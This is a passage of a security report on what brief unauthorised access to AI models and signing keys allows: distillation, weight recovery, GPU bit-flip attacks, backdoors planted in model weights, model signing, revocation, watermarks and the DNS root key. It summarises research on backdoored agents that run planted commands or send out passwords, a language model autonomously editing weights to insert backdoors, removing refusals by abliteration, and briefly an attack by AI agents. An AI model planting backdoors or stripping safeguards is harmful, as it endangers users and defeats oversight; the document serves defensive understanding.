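An intruder who spends an hour in a single conversation gets about 360 answers of this length, far fewer than even the smallest campaign collected. Someone who controls part of the owner's computing cluster might run thousands of conversations at once. With prompts prepared beforehand, they could collect as many answers as DeepSeek did before anyone noticed the intrusion. To judge whether distillation was possible, an owner therefore needs to know the total number of tokens the intruder received, as well as how long the access lasted.

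An intruder who succeeds at distillation keeps a model that works after the access ends and can answer any number of new questions. This resembles full compromise, but the distilled model is usually less capable than the original and strongest on the subjects its training covered. Anthropic says it is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. For an intruder who only wanted a good programming model, the difference from a stolen copy may not matter much.

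### Recovering part of the weights through an interface

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, but public interfaces have also revealed some of the actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries.

A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token the model could produce next. If the internal list contains h numbers, this step is

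s = W × g,

where g is the internal list, W is the layer's table of weights and s is the list of scores. The table W has h columns, and every possible s is a combination of those same columns. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so s is much longer than g. Someone who collects more than h lists of scores will therefore find that only h of them are independent, and the rest are combinations of those.

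Counting the independent lists gives h, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The same lists also reveal W, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found h and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Even where the attack worked, it didn't produce a usable model, because the last layer can't produce output without the layers before it. The attack showed that using a model can reveal information about its weights, particularly when the interface returns detailed scores as well as text.

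### When a single answer does harm

If the group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access only sent prompts, the damage depends on how many answers it received and what they contained. A few hundred replies to casual questions would be of little use for training another model.

A few hundred replies can still do serious harm if one of them is dangerous in itself. An intruder might ask an unreleased model to find a flaw in widely used software and get a working exploit, which they could keep using after the owner closed their account. If an internal model has access to company documents, an intruder could also use it to read a password or a customer's records. Neither would show up as unusually high token use.

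The risk is greatest when the model can act on the owner's systems. Many companies let models run commands, change code or manage accounts. An intruder who can instruct such a model might need only one successful reply to create an administrator account or add a login key. This would give the intruder lasting access, as a well-chosen signature would, but through the permissions the owner gave the model. To find out whether this happened, the owner has to check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

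## What brief access to change weights or trusted keys leaves behind

An intruder who can change a system may do more lasting harm than one who can only read it, because the change remains after the intruder leaves and the owner spreads it by serving the altered model or shipping the altered program. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on interviews with two RAND study authors, describes an attacker who disrupts a manufacturing process by manipulating weights, without needing to steal them.

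### Trusted keys and altered builds

Suppose a software company sends its customers' devices a list of the public keys they should accept, and an intruder who can edit that list for ten minutes adds their own key. The company discovers the break-in, assumes its signing key was compromised, and replaces it, though the intruder may never have touched that key. The next update still contains the intruder's key, so the devices go on accepting anything the intruder signs.

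To shut the intruder out, the company has to compare the list of trusted keys with a separate record of the keys it meant to include, delete the intruder's key and get the corrected list to every device. This fails on any device that has already installed an update, signed by the intruder, that removes the company's own key. Those devices will reject the correction, and someone may have to repair them by hand.

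An intruder can also alter a program before the company signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code to the company's Orion software during the build, and SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers. Replacing a certificate doesn't remove such code, so it mattered that OpenAI also checked its published applications for alterations after the Axios incident. A company can look for such changes by rebuilding the program on a clean machine and comparing the results, though many build processes don't produce identical files twice.

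### Damage from a single flipped bit

An attacker can make some changes to weights without permission to write to them. Because of a fault in memory chips called Rowhammer, a program that reads one row of memory cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or back. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that this works on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

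The researchers tested three NVIDIA GPUs. After about 30 hours on each of four sections of memory, they found eight bits they could flip on an A6000, a workstation model, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They then used four of the eight against five image-recognition models. Two of the flips cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, and the other two had almost no effect.

The difference came from which bit of a weight flipped. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits (the exponent) setting its scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping one of the bits that hold the number's finer digits barely changes it.

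The attacker in these tests was another customer sharing the same GPU, with ordinary user rights. Attacking each model took about 30 minutes. The attack worked only if the victim used software that quickly reassigns freed memory and error correction was off. Turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of its memory.

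That defence has since weakened. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips on four workstation GPUs, including some with two or three wrong bits close together, which error correction can't repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, they crashed the GPU about once an hour and showed that a user without special rights could take control of the system. An owner who judges an incident by the intruder's permissions might therefore underestimate what someone with an ordinary account on a shared GPU could do.

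Planting a hidden behaviour with bit flips is harder than breaking a model with them. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that earlier methods assumed the attacker could flip any bit they chose, and that their reported success typically reflects one favourable result on one device. A flip changes only the copy in memory, so reloading the file removes it.

### Hidden behaviour from small edits

Someone who can edit the weight file can be much more precise. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a date or a company's name. In the Microsoft study *Lazarus, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. They chose neurons that normally contribute almost nothing and changed them to produce a fixed command when the trigger appeared.

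Nemotron-Terminal-8B is a model that operates a computer by typing commands. Editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 example sessions, made it predict a planted command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the others. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to alter. The same number of examples gave a success rate of 51%, and about 2,400 examples gave 83.7%.

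Ordinary tests would probably not have exposed the edits. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks and each edited version completed 37, a gap small enough to be chance. The planted command can be short because it can download a longer program, so the harm depends mainly on the model's permissions. However, most of these success rates come from recorded sessions and measure what the model would have typed next, rather than complete attacks by a model acting freely.

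Planting a backdoor also takes little time or skill. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a cheap DeepSeek language model a plain description of a backdoor and let it edit three small models. The harmless backdoor made the models label favourable reviews as negative when a certain symbol followed the prompt. It worked on 99.2% of favourable reviews, and general benchmark scores changed by less than two percentage points on average. On average, each edit took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

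One of those edits changed only 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, that is about 12 kilobytes, compared with 2.5 gigabytes for the whole model. The size of the weights therefore slows down an intruder who wants to copy them but not one who wants to change them.

The intruder first needs to know something about the weights. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five language models to plant backdoors without running the target model or seeing examples of its task, but let them read the weights. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, in one case by changing 0.02% of a small language model. An intruder who can write to the storage but not read it would have to replace the file with another model or damage it blindly, and users would be more likely to notice either. The largest model in these experiments had 31 billion parameters, so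 the results don't show how small an edit would work on a frontier model.

Edits like these can leave traces. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, without needing the original model for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. They also had two leading AI models inspect the weights directly. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 41% of the edited models clean. GPT-6 Astra labeled none of the edited models clean, but it gave no verdict on nearly all of the clean ones. All the edited models were made with the same method, so an intruder using a different one might avoid detection more often.

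### Whether later training removes a backdoor

An owner who suspects a backdoor could try to overwrite it with further training, but research from before 2025 gave reasons to doubt that this would work. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes early work in which researchers edited weights directly because later training easily overwrote backdoors from poisoned training data. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which has the best-known result, found that some backdoors survived safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger better.

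Newer experiments show that further training can weaken a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made three programming models send out a file of passwords. Training the models on ordinary programming tasks, as a developer would, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. A second stage of training, which rewarded the models for solving tasks, left that rate almost unchanged. When the researchers strengthened the backdoor beforehand, it still worked 76% of the time in one model after both stages.

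A defender can also train a model specifically to remove backdoors. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping this would also remove the unknown one. In 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the model to ignore it removed almost all the rest. When the model had up to four original backdoors at once, the planting step erased only about 36%.

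These researchers could measure their success because they knew the original triggers. After a break-in, the model's owner doesn't know the triggers, so a model that behaves well after retraining may still have a backdoor that nobody has activated.

### Signing the approved weights

It is easier to detect that a file has changed than to work out what the change does. Google (2025) recommends signing models for this reason, describing them as an "uninspectable collection of weights". The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group known as OpenSSF, publishes a standard format for the signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short digest that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The protection works as follows:

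1. The owner tests a version of the model and approves it.
2. Software calculates a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest. OMS can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights.
3. The owner signs the manifest with a private key. One signature protects the whole list.
4. Before a server loads the model, it checks the signature with the owner's public key, calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
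5. If anything differs, the server refuses to load the model and raises an alarm.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signature is kept in a separate file alongside the model, so signing doesn't alter the weights. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, and a signature lets the deploying team verify the model it received from the training team.

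The format doesn't determine how often anyone checks the file, but the server has to check it at every load. If the owner checks only when the model first arrives, an intruder could edit the file the next day and nobody would notice. Owners may be tempted to check only once because hashing takes time. A single processor core hashing 2 gigabytes a second would need 30 minutes for 3.6 TB, though many cores can share the work.

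| What the intruder does | Does a check at every load catch it? |
|---|---|
| Edits the weight file after the owner signed it | Yes, at the next load |
| Puts back an older version that the owner also signed | Only if the server also checks the version |
| Edits the weights before the owner signs them | No, because the manifest describes the altered file |
| Flips bits in memory after loading | No, but the next load restores the correct weights |
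| Signs altered weights with the owner's key | No |
| Adds their own key to the server's trusted list, or disables the check | No |

Changes made before signing are the hardest to deal with, because the altered file then carries a valid signature. Zeng and colleagues write that a signature establishes who signed a model and whether it has changed since, "not whether it is safe". Owners can reduce this risk by signing the versions they save during training as well as the finished model, so that later changes cause a mismatch. They should also inspect the weights before approving them.

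### When the intruder reaches the key that signs the weights

The safety of the weights now depends on the safety of a signing key. An intruder who can write to the model storage and briefly use the key can alter the weights, make a new manifest and sign it. Every server will accept the result. A hardware security module doesn't prevent this, because the intruder needs only one signature and doesn't have to copy the key.

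Either kind of access is much less useful without the other. An intruder who has only the key can sign an altered model but can't put it on the owner's servers, although they might pass it off as genuine to other people. If they have access only to the storage, they can alter the model, but the servers won't load it without a valid signature. The owner should therefore keep the key on a different system from the storage, under different administrators.

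Replacing an exposed key is only part of the remedy. An owner who re-signs everything in storage with the new key without checking it may sign the intruder's version too. The owner first has to compare each file's hash with one recorded before the incident and stored where the intruder couldn't reach it, and sign only the files that match. The servers must then stop accepting the old key, or they will still load the altered model.

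### Restoring a trusted copy

An owner with a trusted earlier copy can often fully regain control of the model itself after an intruder has had write access, even though a small change to the weights can have large effects. Suppose an intruder could write to a company's model storage for an hour on 10 March. The company had approved the weights on 1 March, stored a copy on a disconnected drive and recorded the hashes elsewhere.

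The company recomputes the hashes of the stored files on a machine the intruder never reached. If they match the record, the intruder did not change those files. If they don't, the company restores the old files and restarts every server so that none still has the altered weights in memory. This removes any backdoor from 10 March without anyone having to find its trigger or work out what it did.

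An intruder who could write to the storage but not read it never had a copy of the weights to run elsewhere, and restoring the original weights removes the backdoor. This falls short of full compromise. If the intruder could also read the weights, they keep any copy they stole even after the originals are restored.

The copy has to be older than the intruder's first possible access, and the intruder must not have been able to alter it. An owner who can't date the break-in, as Microsoft couldn't with Storm-0558, may not know which copy to trust. If the model is still in training, restoring an older copy also loses work, which for the company in the example would be nine days' worth. If the altered model ran commands before the company restored it, the intruder may have gained access to other systems, which the company has to check separately.

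Restoration fails altogether when the intruder has changed who can make further changes. Bybit's signers couldn't restore their wallet's old program because the attackers' replacement gave them no authority. Similarly, if an intruder removes a company's key from its customers' devices, the devices will no longer accept the correct list of trusted keys from the company, even if it has a perfect copy.

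## Whether the damage can be undone

Owners can undo changes to a model's weights by restoring an old copy, because they control the servers that load the weights. They can't delete a stolen key or model from the thief's computer, which only the thief controls. The owner of a signing key can still get other people's computers to stop accepting its signatures, but no similar remedy exists for stolen weights.

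### How a browser learns of a revocation

Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, revoking a website certificate works as follows:

1. Someone tells the certification authority. The certificate's owner can request revocation directly, and anyone else can file a problem report. The authority must be able to receive both at any hour.
2. The authority records the certificate as revoked, within 24 hours if it has evidence that the key is compromised.
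3. Within 24 hours of recording the revocation, it publishes a new signed list of the certificates it has revoked.
4. When a browser connects to a website, it checks whether the authority has revoked the site's certificate.

For a long time, Firefox could not reliably detect revoked certificates. It used to ask the certificate authority about each certificate during the connection, through a service called OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol). According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, these requests failed so often that Firefox accepted the certificate whenever no answer came, a policy known as soft-fail. Refusing the connection instead would have made websites unreachable whenever an authority's server was down. But someone who impersonates a website with a stolen key usually controls the victim's connection already, so they can also block the request.

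Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes the replacement, which Mozilla turned on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. Firefox now keeps a compressed record of revoked certificates on the user's computer and checks it at every new connection. It updates the record every 12 hours, downloading about 300 KB a day. The check sends no request that an attacker could block, though an attacker able to block a victim's updates for days might keep the record out of date. Mozilla says that other browsers with local records store only a small fraction of revoked certificates, chosen by guessing which ones matter most.

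If an authority takes the full 24 hours to publish a revocation and Firefox has just updated its record, a desktop user is exposed for about a day and a half after the report, plus the time Mozilla needs to collect the new list. Users of other software may wait much longer. The CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional for authorities in March 2024. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, noted that Let's Encrypt, the largest authority by certificates issued, planned to stop supporting OCSP in May 2025, which he saw as a problem for programs that still relied on it. If such a program soft-fails and has no other source of revocation information, it accepts revoked certificates from that authority until they expire.

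### How expiry limits a stolen key

An expiry date protects people whose software checks dates but never checks for revocation. The maximum lifetime of a website certificate has been 200 days since 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Someone who steals a website's key just after the owner gets a certificate can impersonate the site to such software for up to 200 days now, but only up to 47 under the 2029 limit.

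A certificate's expiry locks out someone who has stolen the key only if the owner also changes the key. Renewing the certificate with the same key gives the thief another 200 days.

Website certificates that last seven days or less count as short-lived. Certificate authorities may revoke them but don't have to, and Mozilla says its approach in Firefox includes exempting them from revocation checks. If someone steals the key to a seven-day certificate, the owner may therefore have no remedy except to wait for it to expire. A week of exposure is tolerable for most websites, and many revocations would take longer than that to reach every program. Some signing systems use keys that last only minutes.

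Certificates for signing software last longer. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) limit those issued since 1 March 2026 to 460 days and do not exempt short-lived certificates from the duty to revoke.

### Why old programs need timestamps

A browser checks a website's certificate while the site is using it, but people may install a program years after its publisher signed it. If every signature stopped working when the certificate expired, publishers would have to re-sign all their old programs every 460 days.

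A timestamp keeps a signed program acceptable after the certificate expires. When a publisher signs a program, the signing software sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, a separate organisation that adds the current time and signs the result. Anyone can later confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. The 460-day limit therefore restricts how long a thief can sign new programs, but has little effect on programs the thief has already signed and timestamped.

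Timestamps also let an authority revoke a certificate without disabling everything the publisher ever signed. The authority can attach a date to the revocation, and computers should still trust programs with an earlier timestamp. After a key compromise, the CA/Browser Forum recommends using the earliest date the owner suspects the compromise began. A thief can't easily backdate a program, because the timestamp comes from an organisation whose key the thief doesn't have.

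Suppose a small software company keeps its signing key on a hardware token, as the Forum's rules have required for publicly trusted certificates since June 2023. On day 0 someone steals the token along with its PIN. The company notices on day 10, and the authority revokes the certificate on day 11. In the meantime the thief signed a malicious program on day 3 and the company released a genuine update on day 5, using a second token with the same key. Both have timestamps. What happens on computers that check for revocation depends on the date the authority chooses:

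| Program | Revocation dated day 0 | Revocation dated day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine version from before the theft | Trusted | Trusted |
| Thief's program from day 3 | Rejected | Trusted |
| Genuine update from day 5 | Rejected | Trusted |
| Anything signed after day 11 | Rejected | Rejected |

Dating the revocation to the day it was issued would leave the signature on the thief's program valid. Dating it to day 0 blocks that program, but it also blocks the genuine update, which the company then has to sign again with a new key. The company may prefer the later date because it breaks less of its own software. The authority is supposed to work out the date with the company, so a company that understates how early the theft could have happened can leave its customers exposed to the thief's program.

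If the company did not know when the token disappeared, it would have to backdate the revocation to the last day it could show the token was safe. Every program timestamped since then would fail verification. Microsoft's investigators could not date the theft of the Storm-0558 key to within seven years, and a software publisher in that position would have to invalidate nearly everything it had signed with the key.

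### What happens on devices that check late or never

A revocation on day 11 doesn't take effect everywhere that day. For code-signing certificates, an authority has to publish a new revocation list only once every seven days, and each list can remain valid for ten. A computer that downloaded a list just before the revocation could rely on it until day 21. An authority that answers live queries has to refresh its answers at least every four days, so even a computer that gets the newest answer might not learn of the revocation until day 15.

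CA/Browser Forum rules partly make up for these delays. When a certificate authority revokes a certificate over a suspected key compromise, it must directly notify any operating system maker that has asked to be told. The maker can then block the certificate through its own update system. The maker can also ask the authority to delay a revocation that would cause widespread disruption.

Some devices never check whether a certificate has been revoked. If the company's certificate had 400 days left on the day of the theft, those devices will accept new malicious programs until day 400. They will keep accepting programs the thief timestamped before then, possibly for years. If the company has a million customers with one device each, and 5% of the devices never check, revocation leaves 50,000 devices exposed. The company can protect them only by persuading their owners to install an update that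 removes the old key.

A device that ran the thief's program on day 3 also stays infected after the revocation. Blocking the program may prevent it from starting again, but won't recover files it has already sent out or remove other software it installed.

### How notarization blocks new misuse

Apple's notarization gives Mac users a second check that can take effect before the certificate is revoked. According to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*, the developer signs a program and uploads it to Apple, whose automated system scans it for malicious content. If the scan finds nothing wrong, Apple issues a ticket and publishes it online, and the developer can also attach it to the program. When someone first installs or runs the program, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper looks for the ticket.

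A thief who has only the signing key can produce a valid signature but not an Apple notarization ticket. OpenAI relied on this after the Axios incident, when it had Apple block new tickets before revoking its old certificate. The owner of a website key has no comparable second check to prevent misuse before a revocation reaches browsers.

If the developer finds an unauthorised program in the notarization records, Apple can also withdraw the ticket for that program alone. This blocks it without affecting genuine programs signed with the same key. According to Apple, Macs check for revoked tickets in the background more often than they fetch new malware signatures, so a block can spread quickly.

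Revoking the certificate itself affects far more software. Apple's *Developer ID certificates* states that programs signed with a revoked certificate can no longer be installed or, if already installed, opened. It mentions no exception for programs signed before the theft, although Apple could usually identify them from the secure timestamp it requires for notarization. OpenAI described a narrower effect, saying that macOS would block new downloads and first launches. If Apple's description is accurate, revoking the certificate immediately could have disabled every Mac application OpenAI had signed with it, including copies that had worked for months.

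It is less clear how quickly a Mac detects that Apple has revoked a certificate. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) inferred that Macs download a list of revoked certificates, because macOS had a scheduled task to check for revocations, initially set to run every three days. Apple may have changed this since.

Notarization has gaps too. A user can override the block, and the scan can miss malware that Apple hasn't seen before. If a thief submits a program before the owner notices the theft, Apple may issue a genuine ticket for it. An offline Mac can accept an attached ticket that Apple has withdrawn, because it can't check the ticket's status.

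### Why nobody can revoke model weights

The remedies for a stolen signing key all depend on computers that the thief doesn't control. A forged update is useless if customers' machines reject it, and a browser maker can change what hundreds of millions of browsers accept. But someone running a stolen model needs only their own machine, which never has to contact the model's owner.

The owner could write software that asks for permission before it loads the model, but a thief would use different software.

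An owner who runs the model as a service can respond to misuse much as a certification authority can. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because Claude ran on systems the company oversees. If the same people had run a copy on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no account to close and would probably never have learned what they were doing.

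A thief can also remove the safeguards inside a stolen model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is stored in the weights, so someone who has them can train the refusals away or suppress them by editing the weights, a method known as abliteration. Many companies also filter prompts and answers, but these filters are separate programs that a thief can leave out.

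The best evidence of how easily safeguards can be removed comes from open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Many of the 8,000 may be variants of the same few models, and the count doesn't measure how well they work. But it shows that people routinely remove safeguards, and a thief with a closed model's weights could use the same methods.

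### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and shared the weights only with approved researchers, but about a week later the weights were on BitTorrent.

BitTorrent has no central server to shut down. Each person who downloads a file can pass pieces of it to others, so the number of sources grows with demand. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the model or helped people download it. The requests could make the files harder to find, but could not remove them from computers that already had them. By mid-March, programmers were running the smaller versions on ordinary laptops.

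Meta lost control of who could use the model within about three weeks of announcing it, and cutting off whoever leaked the files would not have restored that control. That July, Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses. The leaked copies still worked, but most people no longer had reason to prefer them.

### What a forensic watermark can do

An owner who can't disable a stolen copy may still be able to identify it by a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records which copy they came from. If a company marks the copy at each data centre differently and changes the marks every week, the mark in a stolen model that turns up later shows roughly where and when the thief took it. The company could then close the route the thief used and take legal action.

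Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that stores the time and place in a 128-bit message. They added error-correcting bits so that a damaged message would still be readable, then encoded the result by slightly changing randomly chosen weights in one layer. They picked changes that ordinary further training was unlikely to disturb. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on an NVIDIA A100 chip.

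They then trained the model containing that layer on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits came out wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message. They assumed that other layers would behave the same way and did not test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose.

That is a serious gap, because a thief has every reason to try. The test also used little training. In the same team's compression experiments, a thief's repair work took between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 800 times as many as in this test. A thief using that method would also have altered most of the weights by compressing them before retraining. The result supports using watermarks against careless thieves, but it doesn't show that a mark would survive the theft the paper warns about.

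If each data centre's copy carries a different mark, a thief who obtained two copies could compare them to find at least some of the marked weights, because the underlying model is the same. Separate marks also complicate signing approved weights, because each copy has its own hash and the owner has to sign each one.

The owner needs the suspect weights to read the watermark. The owner can get them if they are leaked on a public website, but not if the thief keeps the model private or sells only its answers. Finding the watermark in someone else's copy is strong evidence of theft, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that no theft took place.

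### Whether stolen weights lose their value

Stolen weights keep working indefinitely, but they can become obsolete, as the leaked LLaMA models did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It also found that the median leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks.

On those figures, someone who steals the best model on the day of its release could expect to download a comparable one free about four months later. A slow theft may therefore not be worth finishing. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, hiding a compressed copy in the output of a text-only service would take 188 days, and a comparable free model would typically have been available for two months by then. Hiding it in the output of a service with images would take less than four days, leaving the thief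 nearly four months before a comparable model became free.

The four-month gap is an average over general ability and may be wider or narrower for a particular skill. CBS News reports that Moonshot AI says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A thief might also take a model before its release, which would add to the head start.

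A thief needs computing power to use the weights, and the amount depends on the purpose. The single Apple computer that ran Kimi K3 could produce at most about 46,000 tokens (35,000 words) a day, which is plenty for one person with a few difficult questions. A company selling the model's answers to the public would need many groups of chips like the 32 in the simulation described earlier, and would have to buy or rent them while its head start was shrinking. At RAND's 2024 estimate, 100 million tokens would cost under $500, so the expense deters a commercial rival far more than someone planning a single attack.

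The theft of a model's weights causes its owner's business a large but temporary loss. A competitor with a stolen copy gains some months, but the owner will probably release a better model in that time.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the harm a model can do, because a stolen model keeps its abilities when better models appear. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after six better models have been released. A thief who wants to cause harm needs only a model that is good enough for the task.

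One answer is that the theft matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model, because the thief could have used that one instead. Defenders benefit from wide access too. CBS News describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on leading closed models blocked its work. The companies also argued in the letter that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the opposite at least as likely.

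This answer is reasonable for abilities that open models will soon have anyway. It fails if the companies that publish weights hold back their most dangerous models, because then no free equivalent would arrive after four months, and the stolen copy would remain one of very few outside its owner's control. Even if an equivalent does arrive, the thief has had the model during the months when software makers and health authorities have had the least time to prepare for what it can do. Any exploit or weapon design produced in that time remains usable after equivalent models are freely available.

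## Signing systems designed to limit the damage of a stolen key

Some devices never check whether a key has been revoked, so some engineers design systems in advance to limit what a stolen key can do. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) assumes that an attacker will obtain at least one of the keys that an update system trusts. In the systems then in use, one key was usually enough to install malicious software on users' computers, and many developers had no secure way to revoke that key. Samuel and colleagues wanted updates to stay safe even while an attacker held some of the keys, a property they call survivability.

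An attacker who can get any file signed is equivalent to one who has the key, but only while the access lasts. A good design should therefore make the key hard to copy and limit what an attacker can do with a single signature.

### Hardware modules and quorums

A hardware security module (HSM) makes a key hard to copy but doesn't limit its use. Samuel and colleagues describe two break-ins in August 2008 that show the difference. Fedora, a version of Linux, kept its signing key in a passphrase-protected file, and staff typed the passphrase on the signing server for every software release. An intruder who recorded the keystrokes could have stolen the key. Red Hat, which sells another version of Linux, kept its key in custom hardware that released it only to someone physically at the machine.

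Red Hat believed its key was safe, but an attacker had used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat had no secure way to make customers' machines reject those versions. Fedora sent out a new key in a package signed with the old one, but a thief with the old key could have sent out their own key the same way.

A quorum limits use of the key by having the HSM sign only after a set number of people, say three out of seven, have each presented a credential such as a smartcard. An intruder who steals one card or takes over one approver's computer can't get a signature. The intruder would have to recruit, rob or deceive three people, though deceiving them can be easy if they all read the request on the same altered website, as Bybit found.

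The protection also depends on how long an approval lasts. If three people unlock the device in the morning and leave it unlocked, anyone who controls the server can sign all day. DigiNotar's intruder probably benefited from keys that staff had left active. Requiring approval for every signature prevents this, but may be too slow for a company that signs hundreds of files a day.

### The internet's root key

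A key that signs only a few times a year can stay in a safe, on a switched-off device, the rest of the time. The best-known example is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of servers. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) can reject false answers. All the signatures trace back to this one root key.

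IANA, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers, usually takes the root key out of storage for a ceremony four times a year. At a typical ceremony, the root key signs a set of working keys, which then sign the root of the DNS for three months, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. A thief who copied a working key could forge root data for a few months at most, because resolvers accept a working key only while they have a current signature on it from the root key.

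IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for the root key itself:

- The key stays in an HSM with a high security rating. IANA may export it only in encrypted form, for backup and for transport between its facilities.
- Three of seven crypto officers must each insert a smartcard to activate the HSM, and enough of them must stay for as long as it is active. They come from separate organisations and can't work for IANA's operator, its parent body ICANN or Verisign, the company that runs the working keys.
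- Seven other people hold shares of the secret that encrypts the backups, and it takes five of them to rebuild it.
- A root signature is valid for at most 21 days and must expire within 180 days of the signing.

IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* also provides for internal, external and staff witnesses.

An intruder on IANA's network can't sign with the root key between ceremonies, because the HSM is off. Someone who altered the equipment at a ceremony might get the root key to sign a false set of working keys. A signature that followed the rules would be valid for three weeks at most, and the attacker would still need a way to feed false answers to resolvers. But an HSM that receives only a digest can't check the dates, so the people at the ceremony and their software have to enforce the limit.

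A burglar who opened the safes and the officers' deposit boxes could in principle assemble a working system, because the policy requires each facility to store everything needed to activate its HSMs. The PIN adds no protection, since all the smartcards use the same one and the policy publishes it. IANA therefore also seals its equipment in numbered, tamper-evident bags. The policy calls undetected theft or use of the key "completely unacceptable", and the bags should at least make such theft or use detectable.

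If IANA staff lose track of a smartcard or backup device holding a new key on the way to a facility, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. This strict rule is easy to follow before the key enters service, because nobody relies on it yet and replacing it requires only another key ceremony.

Replacing the root key takes years. IANA generated the newest key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, but did not start signing with it until 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says the switch went to plan, although ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. IANA will revoke the old key in January 2027. The only earlier change was in October 2018, a year late. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* says the delay gave operators time to check their settings and gave ICANN time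 to reach software developers who had not added the new key.

Replacing the root key in an emergency would be much harder than making a planned change. Under the policy, IANA need only be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice. Many resolvers also learn of a new root key automatically. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes how they accept it after seeing it signed by the current key for a certain period. A thief who had copied the current key and could control what a resolver received throughout that period might therefore get the resolver to accept the thief's own key.

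Rare ceremonies also tempt operators to sign ahead. The April 2020 ceremony, held early in the COVID-19 pandemic, produced signatures for three quarters instead of one, as did the next ceremony in February 2021. IANA had to guard the extra signatures until they were due, because anyone who had them and the matching working keys could have used them without the root key. An offline key best limits the damage from brief access when its owner can hold ceremonies regularly.

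### The Update Framework

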